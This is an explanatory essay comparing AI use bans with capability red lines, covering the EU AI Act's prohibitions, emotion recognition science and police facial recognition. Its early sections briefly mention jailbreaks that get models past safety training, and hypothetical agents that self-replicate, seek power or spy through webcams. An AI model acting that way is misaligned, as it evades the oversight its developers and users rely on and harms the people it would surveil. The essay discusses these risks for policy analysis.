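# Bans on specific AI uses compared with red lines on dangerous AI capabilities

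## What a use ban and a capability red line are

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed two main kinds of outright prohibition on artificial intelligence. A use ban forbids using AI for a specific purpose or in a specific setting, such as reading employees' emotions from their faces. A capability red line forbids building or releasing an AI system that can do a specific dangerous thing, such as guide a person through making a biological weapon. The European Union has had use bans in force since 2025. Capability red lines exist mostly as proposals and voluntary commitments.

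A use ban applies to what someone does with an AI system, so the same face recognition software can be legal in one case and illegal in another. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, generally bans police from using it in a shopping mall to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people as they walk past. This is the standard example in *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A judge may still authorise live matching to search for a kidnapped child if the country has passed a law allowing it. If the police run the software later on saved footage to identify a shoplifter, the European Commission classes the use as "high-risk", which means the system is legal but has to meet strict requirements. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that someone who runs face recognition at home for private reasons has no duties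 under the Act, although the company that sold the system does.

Changing the setting does little to make an AI model safe if the model can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous pathogen. A public-health laboratory may have good reasons to want such a model, but thieves can copy the laboratory's files, and outsiders keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safety training. A use ban would cover an attack, but it could be enforced only after someone had released the pathogen, and the penalty would fall on a person who had already accepted far worse risks than a fine. People who worry about such models therefore want a rule about the model itself.

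### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Published discussions often draw a slightly different distinction, between uses and behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, describes unacceptable uses as human misuse of AI, and unacceptable behaviours as actions that an AI system must not take whether or not they serve a human request. In its example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) can access people's webcams but must not spy through them, even if spying would help it finish a legitimate task.

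An article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same division. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* pairs use bans with rules on how AI systems behave. A use ban on mass surveillance stops a city from watching its streets with AI, even though the system can do it. The matching behaviour rule stops an AI agent from tracking its owner's neighbours, even when the owner tells it to. For impersonation, the use ban forbids a person to have a system mimic somebody else, and the behaviour rule forbids the system to pass itself off as human.

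A behaviour red line is a rule that an AI system must never do a named thing, whether or not it is able to. The distinction between rules on use and rules on behaviour affects when authorities intervene. Russell and his co-authors expect authorities to enforce rules on use after the fact, with penalties, as they do with most rules on human conduct. For behaviours, they expect a mixture of design requirements before release and penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can prevent it. The OECD article takes a stricter view, arguing that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, so safety must be proven beforehand. Its model is the nuclear industry, where an operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before switching the plant on.

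Neither article gives capabilities their own heading, which leaves a gap because refusing to do something is different from being unable to do it. One of the OECD article's behaviour rules would make systems "unable" to conduct public surveillance, while the next would make them refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. A model that refuses may still be able to help, and a user who finds the right jailbreak will get that help. Jailbreaks would not work if the model had never acquired the relevant knowledge.

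Self-replication illustrates the difference between a behaviour red line and a capability red line. To copy itself, an AI system would have to reach its own files, find another computer with enough power, move the files there and start them running. An agent that looks after a company's servers might have all these skills without ever using them to copy itself. A behaviour red line makes that agent unlawful only if it makes an unapproved copy of itself, while a capability red line makes it unlawful as soon as a test shows that it could.

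The capability red line covers harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, and some of the skills it covers are ones customers pay for. The behaviour red line does not cover those harmless systems, but it leaves the dangerous ability in place and depends on predicting what a system will do in situations nobody has tried yet.

Capability red lines and behaviour red lines also call for different evidence. To show that a model has crossed a capability red line, a tester needs to get it to do the dangerous thing once, in a sealed environment. Showing that a model has not crossed the line is harder, since the tester may simply have failed to bring the ability out. To show that a model will keep to a behaviour red line, the developer has to vouch for its response to practically every input, including inputs from people who are trying to trick it. According to the OECD article, the developers of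 today's large language models probably cannot do this, and should therefore change how they build AI. Anyone who doubts that such a change will soon be feasible has a reason to prefer limits on capabilities, or else to think that behaviour rules will remain aspirations for some time.

### Developers, deployers and exceptions

A prohibition also has to specify who must follow it. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system, though the Act excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a call centre a tool for detecting anger in its employees' voices, the firm is the developer and the call centre is the deployer.

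Capability red lines generally bind developers, but use bans can bind sellers as well as deployers, at least in the EU. Most of the AI Act's prohibitions cover selling a system or putting it into service as well as using it, so the software firm and the call centre would both be in breach. The exception is live facial recognition by police, where the Act prohibits only the use, so a company can offer the software for sale without breaching that ban.

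A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its developer may have thousands of business customers and little idea what each of them does with it, so a ban on specific uses gives the developer little guidance on what to build. Rules about capabilities do give that guidance, which is one reason why proposals for capability red lines concentrate on these models.

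Prohibitions can also be absolute or conditional. An absolute prohibition has no exceptions. The AI Act, for example, bans using AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. A conditional prohibition allows the use in specified circumstances. Under the Act, police may use live facial recognition only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start first and request it within 24 hours.

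Limits on capabilities can be conditional in the same way. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that the most advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation. A developer whose system crosses a threshold may therefore continue if its safeguards are good enough, and the debate is then about whether the safeguards work rather than what the model can do.

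### Can it be defined, seen and punished?

A prohibition does little good unless it meets three conditions. It must be precise enough for a developer or a police chief to tell what it covers. Someone outside the organisation it binds must be able to detect a breach. And some authority must be able to punish the breach or, preferably, stop it.

In the mall camera case, the banned use is fairly easy to define, since "live", "police" and "publicly accessible" all have settled meanings or can be given them. A breach is harder to detect, because a camera that matches faces looks exactly like one that does not, and an inspector would need the software or its logs. It is at least obvious whom to punish, and the maximum fine for a prohibited practice under the Act is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

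It is hard to define how much help the pathogen model would have to give to cross a red line, because what counts as effective advice on weapons depends on what the user already knows and intends, according to a World Economic Forum publication. Breaches are also hard to detect, since an outsider needs access to the model and the skill to test it, and a developer can keep its strongest model in-house. Punishing the developer is straightforward in principle, but a fine does not recover copies of the model that are already in circulation.

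Prohibitions of the same kind also vary a lot in how clearly they can be defined. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is hard to tell apart from ordinary competence, since an agent that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its job. Russell and his co-authors propose that a good red line should be clear, prohibit something obviously unacceptable, and apply in the same way across contexts, places and times. Most use bans would fail that last test by design, because they depend on context, as in the camera example. This is less a defect in use bans than a sign that the authors wrote the test with behaviour in mind.

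### Who argues for each

Support for use bans comes largely from human-rights and civil-liberties organisations, and from researchers who doubt that some of the products work. Support for capability red lines comes largely from AI scientists and others who fear a catastrophe, either from deliberate misuse or from humans losing control of the systems. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the practices on the EU's list as violating fundamental rights by their very nature, an objection that would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. The argument for capability red lines is that the possible harm is very large and could not be undone.

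Many people support both use bans and capability red lines. Human-rights experts and AI pioneers signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, and a list of candidate red lines published by the World Economic Forum includes discrimination and defamation as well as self-replication and weapons of mass destruction. The two positions are compatible because a police camera and a pathogen model pose different problems. Concerns about dangerous capabilities also come up in discussions of use bans. When the Commission consulted EU governments about the list of banned practices, one suggested adding AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk but marked the idea for further monitoring.

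### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main example of use bans in force, and it sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The top tier covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, which must meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. The third covers systems that raise a transparency risk, such as chatbots, whose users should know that they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, faces no new rules. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* explains that the tiers apply only to AI systems, so general-purpose models fall outside them. Developers of those models have separate duties on transparency and copyright, and if a model may pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities), they must also assess and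 reduce that risk. This last duty is the part of the Act closest to a capability red line, because it depends on what a model can do, but it requires developers to manage the danger and does not prohibit the capability.

According to the Commission's report, the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum says enforcement became possible on 2 August 2025. The dates differ because, under the original timetable reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, while the Act as a whole, including the other enforcement rules, applied from a year later. In May 2026 EU countries were still designating their enforcement authorities. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission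 gained its powers to enforce them a year later.

The table lists the AI Act's prohibitions as they stand in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Point of Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions they would not otherwise make | Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely |
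| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely |
| (ba) | Generating realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Explicit consent |
| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | Defences under national law, such as criminal investigation |
| (c) | Social scoring | Treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
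| (d) | Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases | None |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired data; some police work |
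| (h) | Live facial recognition by police in public spaces | Three objectives, with authorisation |

Counts of these prohibitions vary. Guides from before the summer of 2026 list eight, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later added points (ba) and (bb), which apply from 2 December 2026. The Commission counts those two points as one prohibition, for a total of nine.

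## The case for banning emotion recognition as scientifically invalid

Emotion recognition is AI that infers a person's feelings from the face, voice or other bodily signals. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon have all sold it, though Microsoft has since withdrawn its version. Its uses range from security cameras that look for "angry" people to interview software marketed as a way to weed out bored applicants, according to The Verge's *AI ‘Emotion Recognition’ Can’t Be Trusted*.

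The usual reason for banning a use of AI is that it violates people's rights. Critics of emotion recognition add that it does not work and cannot be made to work. These systems infer an inner state, such as anger, from an outward sign, such as a scowl. But people often feel angry without scowling, and often scowl for other reasons. Better cameras and larger models would detect scowls more accurately, but they would not make the inference of anger more reliable, so a ban would not take away anything useful.

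### What a scowl reveals

The main evidence is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review that the Association for Psychological Science commissioned from five emotion researchers with opposing views. They spent two years examining more than 1,000 studies to assess whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial expression that reveals the emotion.

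The reviewers set four conditions for reading an emotion from a face. People must make the expression often when they feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely when they do not (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies, situations and cultures (generalisability), and there must be independent evidence that the person has the emotion (validity). The reviewers counted a reliability of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

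For spontaneous expressions, the reviewers drew on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people a film clip or photograph expected to provoke an emotion, then recorded their facial movements. The expected expression appeared 22% of the time on average, and between 11% and 35% of the time for individual emotions. Barrett gave slightly different figures for anger in different interviews. The Verge quoted Barrett as saying that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time, while the figure in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) was about 25%. A higher figure, about 35%, includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. All of these figures are weak on the reviewers' scale.

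An employer's software has to work in the opposite direction, estimating the probability of anger from a scowl. That probability depends on how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose a camera checks an employee 10,000 times, and the employee is angry on 500 of those occasions. If the employee scowls on 25% of the angry occasions, the camera records 125 angry scowls. If the employee also scowls on 5% of the other 9,500 occasions, perhaps from concentration or indigestion, it records another 475. Anger then accounts for 125 of the 600 scowls, or 21%. Software that detected every scowl and labelled it as anger would be wrong about four times out of five, and would miss three quarters of the occasions when the employee was angry.

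Only the 25% in this example comes from research. Nobody can estimate the other figures with confidence because, as Barrett and colleagues found, most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the associated emotion. Other findings also cast doubt on reading emotions from faces. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 produced the smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

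Much of the older evidence for universal expressions came from experiments in which people matched a posed face to a word from a short list. People agree less when they can answer freely, since they may then call a scowl "determined" or "puzzled".

### Newer studies and newer models

Later research has been mixed. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario.

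By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, using 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. This is good evidence that faces carry more information than six stereotyped expressions do. It is less helpful to an employer, because a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can still often be wrong about individuals.

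Multimodal language models, which process text, sound and images together, pose a bigger problem for the critics. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) calls emotion recognition with these models a rapidly growing frontier. Such a model can combine a face with tone of voice, words and setting, which is close to what the 2019 reviewers recommended. They thought that face-only systems were at best incomplete, but that many measurements, taken in context and preferably fitted to the individual, might identify emotions reliably. The claim that no amount of engineering could help therefore goes further than the evidence it was based on.

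High scores from these models would still need careful interpretation, because a model could do well on some recordings by following the words and ignoring the voice. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on speech with conflicting emotional cues, points out that datasets differ in how clearly the words alone reveal the speaker's emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this.

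Researchers also have no independent way to check whether an emotion label is correct. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report or what observers think. A model that matched observers' labels perfectly would show that it judges faces as people do, but people may share the same stereotypes. Matching participants' own reports would be stronger evidence that the model recognises emotions. A regulator who demanded more than that would be setting a standard that no human meets either.

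### How the objection reached the AI Act

The AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, raised the scientific objection before the review appeared. Its *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) compared "affect recognition" to phrenology and physiognomy, the discredited practices of judging character from the skull and the face. The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) urged regulators to outlaw such software wherever it could seriously affect someone's life, for example when an employer chooses whom to hire. The institute made this its top priority because the science did not justify the technology and there was still time to stop it spreading, according to the AI Now Institute's *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions*.

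The European Commission left the ban out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, calling the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and saying it should be prohibited except for well-specified uses such as health or research. Legislators then added a narrower ban, Article 5(1)(f).

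EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the ban in recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act. The recital cites doubts about the scientific basis of these systems and lists their key shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings, in the same order, in the research on facial expressions. The recital also cites discrimination, intrusion into people's rights, and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

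Denmark's digital regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, puts it more bluntly in *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page leaflet on the ban. The first reason it gives is that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The EU AI Act's ban covers AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The ban applies only when several conditions are all met.

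The ban covers only systems that infer an emotion. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025), guidance from the regulator Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives the example of an invented product that films staff in meetings. The product is legal if it only counts smiles, but illegal if it concludes from them that an employee is enthusiastic. Pain and tiredness count as physical states rather than emotions, so an employer may use AI to detect drowsy pilots. According to the guidance, the distinction will often need a case-by-case judgement, because an emotion such as anger can also raise the pulse.

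The ban covers only inferences drawn from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as a facial image or a voice. The Commission's guidelines take this condition, which is not in Article 5(1)(f) itself, from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The guidelines exclude written text, so the ban does not stop an employer from using AI to look for anger in employees' emails.

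The ban covers only people in a position of dependence at work or in education. The guidelines interpret both settings broadly, to include job interviews, remote work and university admissions. The ban does not protect customers or visitors. If a shop's cameras analyse customers and also capture staff, the shop need only avoid tracking employees and have sufficient safeguards under the guidelines.

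The exemptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. Monitoring employees for stress or burnout does not qualify either. The Danish regulator would allow tools that help autistic employees or students, but only if no suitable alternative exists.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes cases where it is unclear whether the ban applies. One is a meeting transcription tool that detects emotions as a secondary function. Another is a system that infers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) does not mention them. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers them anyway.

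### Problems with the scientific argument

If emotion recognition does not work in an office, it does not work in a shop or a police station either. Yet the Act allows it there as a high-risk use, and the Commission has declined to widen the ban. The medical exception is defensible, since the maker of a certified device must produce evidence that it performs as intended. The safety exception is harder to justify scientifically, because if facial expressions are a poor guide to anger, they are no more reliable when someone might get hurt.

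A second difficulty is that the ban applies however accurate a system is. A developer who proved that a system was right 95% of the time would still break the law by selling it to employers. This makes enforcement easier, because inspectors have to establish only what a system is for, not how well it works, but the ban could outlive its scientific justification. Someone whose only objection is that these systems are invalid should prefer a rule that bans the sale of each system until independent tests show that it works, which is roughly how regulators treat medicines.

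A ban can also rule out useful applications, because even a weak signal can be worth having when the user only cares about averages. A company that wants to know which of its presentations staff enjoy does not need to be right about each person, provided the errors are not systematic. The Danish regulator's hypothetical product, which does this among other things, would be illegal.

However, errors are often systematic. Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software* describes "aggression detectors" in schools and hospitals that treated coughs as aggression. It also describes a test on photographs of basketball players, in which one commercial system rated Black players as more aggressive and another as more contemptuous, despite their smiles.

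These mistakes do harm mostly when someone believes them. If a head teacher trusts a false report of aggression, a pupil can be suspended, whereas a report that everyone ignores only wastes money. Such harm can happen without AI, and Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that defendants whose faces seem untrustworthy receive harsher sentences. But correct reports can hurt people too. An employee who is furious with a manager has good reason to keep it private, and accurate software would take that choice away. Improving the system would therefore reduce the harm from error but increase the harm from exposure.

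Laws against false advertising deal with only part of this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they remain in force alongside the AI Act, as does employment and data protection law. Advertising laws could stop a company from advertising a scowl detector as an anger detector. But the person harmed by a bad reading is not the buyer, who is usually an employer. If the seller disclosed the error rate, it would have made no false claim, and the employer could still use the system.

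In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings, and ordered the bank to stop. The decision gives reason to doubt that the ban on emotion recognition was strictly necessary. The ban's advantage over data protection law is that it applies before anyone has been monitored and does not require an authority to weigh each employer's interests against those of its staff.

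### Lies, criminality and sexual orientation

Other claims to read people's faces fail for different reasons, and some may be valid. Lie detection can be tested, because an experimenter can know who is lying, but its record is poor. The journalist Dan Robitzki describes a $900 million effort to spot travellers showing stress, fear or deception, with no evidence that it ever worked. The Danish regulator thinks Article 5(1)(f) covers software that assesses a job applicant's honesty from face or voice, although honesty is not an emotion.

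Criminality is not a feature of the face. A system trained on photographs of convicts would learn whom the police arrest and the courts convict, and present the result as a fact about those people's nature. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* connects this kind of judgement to physiognomy and its association with Nazi race science.

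The objection that a system is scientifically invalid matters least when the system infers sexual orientation. People can report their own orientation, so researchers could check the system's answers, and an accurate system would be more dangerous than one that guessed, especially in a country that punishes homosexuality. The AI Act prohibits using biometric data to infer sexual orientation, regardless of accuracy.

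### Power over workers and pupils

The same reasoning supports a ban on emotion recognition at work even if the technology worked perfectly. Employees can rarely refuse to be filmed in a meeting, and pupils can hardly walk out of an exam. Employers and schools also decide what happens to the people they monitor. Employees under constant observation would have to control their facial expressions as well as do their work, whether or not the software was accurate.

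The Future of Privacy Forum considers this imbalance of power the main reason for the ban. The imbalance explains more of the ban's text than the science does, including why it protects staff but not customers, and why an aid for an autistic employee is acceptable but a tool for measuring job satisfaction is not. It is also the more durable reason, since better models would not weaken it. The scientific evidence still matters because it shows that employers currently lose very little from the ban.

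Power only partly explains the ban's scope, though. Article 5(1)(f) does not cover employers analysing staff emails, even though they have the same power over staff in that case, or police questioning a suspect, over whom they have far more power.

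## The case for banning facial recognition as a threat to rights

Facial recognition results are easier to check than readings of someone's emotions, because a face either belongs to the person named or does not. Critics therefore cannot argue that facial recognition is bound to fail, as they argue about emotion recognition.

Campaigners for a ban make two arguments. The first is that the software misidentifies people, more often in some groups than in others, and that police officers believe its matches. The second is that error-free software would let the authorities identify anyone in public. Better accuracy weakens the first argument but strengthens the second, because a more accurate system is more useful to a government that wants to watch its opponents.

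Politicians often make both arguments together. When five Democrats reintroduced a bill in September 2026 to stop US federal agencies using facial recognition, Representative Rashida Tlaib said the technology pinned crimes on innocent people. Senator Edward Markey said immigration agencies were using it to "track, target, intimidate and surveil communities", according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). These complaints are consistent, because software can identify most people correctly and still be disastrously wrong about a few, but they call for different remedies.

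### Wrongful arrests

Investigators often take an image of an unknown suspect, such as one from a shop's security camera, and search a large database for similar faces. Most of the known wrongful arrests from facial recognition in the United States began with this kind of retrospective search rather than with live matching against a watchlist.

Police have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after false facial recognition matches. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, published in June 2026, counts Robert Dillon as the fifteenth. Officers arrested him in August 2024 on a warrant obtained by police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*. The known total has roughly doubled since April 2024, when *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition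 Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) counted at least seven. Most of the people arrested are Black, although Dillon is white.

Some people wrongly arrested after false matches have spent months in jail. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. They were acting on a warrant from police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes a man who spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

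Fifteen known mistaken arrests are few compared with the number of searches. New York City's police alone ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's campaign page *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. But nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many arrests began with a match and how many mistakes never came to light, and defendants do not always learn that software identified them.

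An arrest also requires an officer who trusts the result. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, describes officers who are given a match and look for evidence to confirm it rather than rule it out. Police departments often respond by warning officers that a match is only a lead. Wessler argues that investigating the lead further can make the problem worse. Suppose a detective puts the matched photograph in a line-up. The software selected that face because it looks like the culprit's, so a witness may well choose it too, and the detective then has what seem to be two independent pieces of evidence. Greater accuracy could even make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because officers would have more reason to trust each match.

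### Accuracy and unequal error rates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that tests facial recognition software, reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of database searches in 2018, compared with 4% in 2014. The 2018 tests used mostly good photographs, and a blurred still from a shop camera is harder to match.

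In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. The sponsors of the federal bill still say that people of colour could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely matched, probably based on this study. That figure is the top of a range, and it comes from tests of whether two photographs show the same person, which is easier than searching a database.

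Biometric Update reports that most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, but that the top-ranked ones show very small differences between groups in the latest benchmarks. ACLU of Maryland points out that testing has repeatedly found more false matches for women, older people, young people and people of colour. Both findings can be true, because a suspect's risk of a false match depends on which algorithm the local police bought and when they last updated it.

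Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when it scans a crowd, because almost everyone in the crowd is not on the watchlist. Suppose live cameras scan 50,000 people, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. If the system spots 9 of those 10 and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the others, it would produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. About 85% of its alerts would be wrong, even though it had judged 99.9% of the crowd correctly.

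The result depends heavily on the false-alert rate. All the rates in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumed false-alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 9 | 5% |

An average false alert rate can also hide an unfair distribution. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 for most people in this crowd but 1 in 1,000 for a minority of 5,000, everyone outside the minority would receive about 4.5 false alerts in total. The minority, a tenth of the crowd, would receive about 5, more than half of all false alerts.

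Police have some control over these numbers. They can require a closer resemblance before the system raises an alert, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. They can also shorten the watchlist, so each passer-by has fewer faces to be mistaken for. A false alert on the street need not lead to jail if an officer properly checks the person's identity, though being stopped is still unpleasant. *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, cites a BBC report about a man whom the technology mistook for someone on the wanted list.

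### What a perfect system would do

Even with no false alerts, the police in this example would have checked the faces of 49,990 people they had no reason to suspect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

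Following somebody around a city used to take a team of officers, so police had to choose their targets. Facial recognition across a network of cameras makes it easy to follow everyone, and to find out later who attended a protest or visited a clinic. People can't avoid this tracking by leaving their phones at home. In *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), the campaign group Fight for the Future warns of "databases of everyone's identity, movements, and affiliations" that could cover years. It expects this result whether the immigration agency ICE runs the software itself or receives data from cameras at a hardware store.

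Facial recognition can harm people even when it identifies them correctly. Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, has used it to turn lawyers away at the door, according to Ban the Scan, and a more accurate system would have done so more reliably.

The success argument is strongest against live scanning and permanent records of people's movements. It is weaker against a single search for the face of a murder suspect, which tells the police little about anybody else. It is also weaker if the police delete every scan that does not match their watchlist, because passers-by would leave no trail. Supporters of a ban can reply that a later government could quickly abolish the deletion rule, and the cameras would already be in place.

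### Bans in American cities and a federal bill

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, later passed their own bans, and Portland's also covers private businesses open to the public. Some police forces have got around city bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

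Other places later relaxed their bans. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, but in 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council let police use it to investigate violent offences. Virginia banned local police from almost all use of it in 2021, then replaced the ban a year later with a law that set conditions, including that the software score at least 98% in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. That standard addresses errors, but not the argument that facial recognition threatens rights even when it works. If campaigners rely mainly on wrongful arrests to argue for bans, lawmakers may lift those bans once the software improves.

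New York may be next to restrict facial recognition. Four state bills would ban its use by police, landlords, schools and places open to the public, and the city council has two bills of its own. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a city bill on shops, venues and other public accommodations, according to S.T.O.P., a local campaign group.

The federal bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, would stop federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other lasting physical characteristics. Although it is called a moratorium, the ban would last until Congress passed another act to lift it. Markey's office announced the bill's reintroduction on 25 September 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service reprinted in part.

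According to IANS, the bill would enforce its moratorium by barring agencies from spending federal money on the systems and barring courts from admitting information that agencies collected in breach of the law. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue. Some federal grants would go only to states and local governments that adopted similar moratoriums, which would put pressure on police forces that Congress does not directly control. The bill would not stop private companies from collecting face data, so it would leave much of the problem that Fight for the Future describes unsolved.

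Congress has not passed earlier versions, including the one described in the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023). A narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, was introduced in February 2026. It would cover only ICE and the border agency CBP, but it would also make them delete the data they had collected for these systems, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). Deletion is important to the success argument because a ban on future searches alone would leave the databases intact, and they could be used again if the ban were repealed.

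### The British government's case for safeguards

The British government has decided to regulate police facial recognition and expand it, and set out its plans on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the technology the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, also compared it with fingerprints and DNA, and argued that proper legal safeguards and an officer making the final decision would make people much safer.

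Ministers and police point to arrests made using facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police made 1,300 in the two years to December 2025. Fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, about one a day, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The police also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%. The arrests are better evidence than the fall in crime, which could have had other causes. Comparing the crime figures with those for similar areas without cameras would make them more informative.

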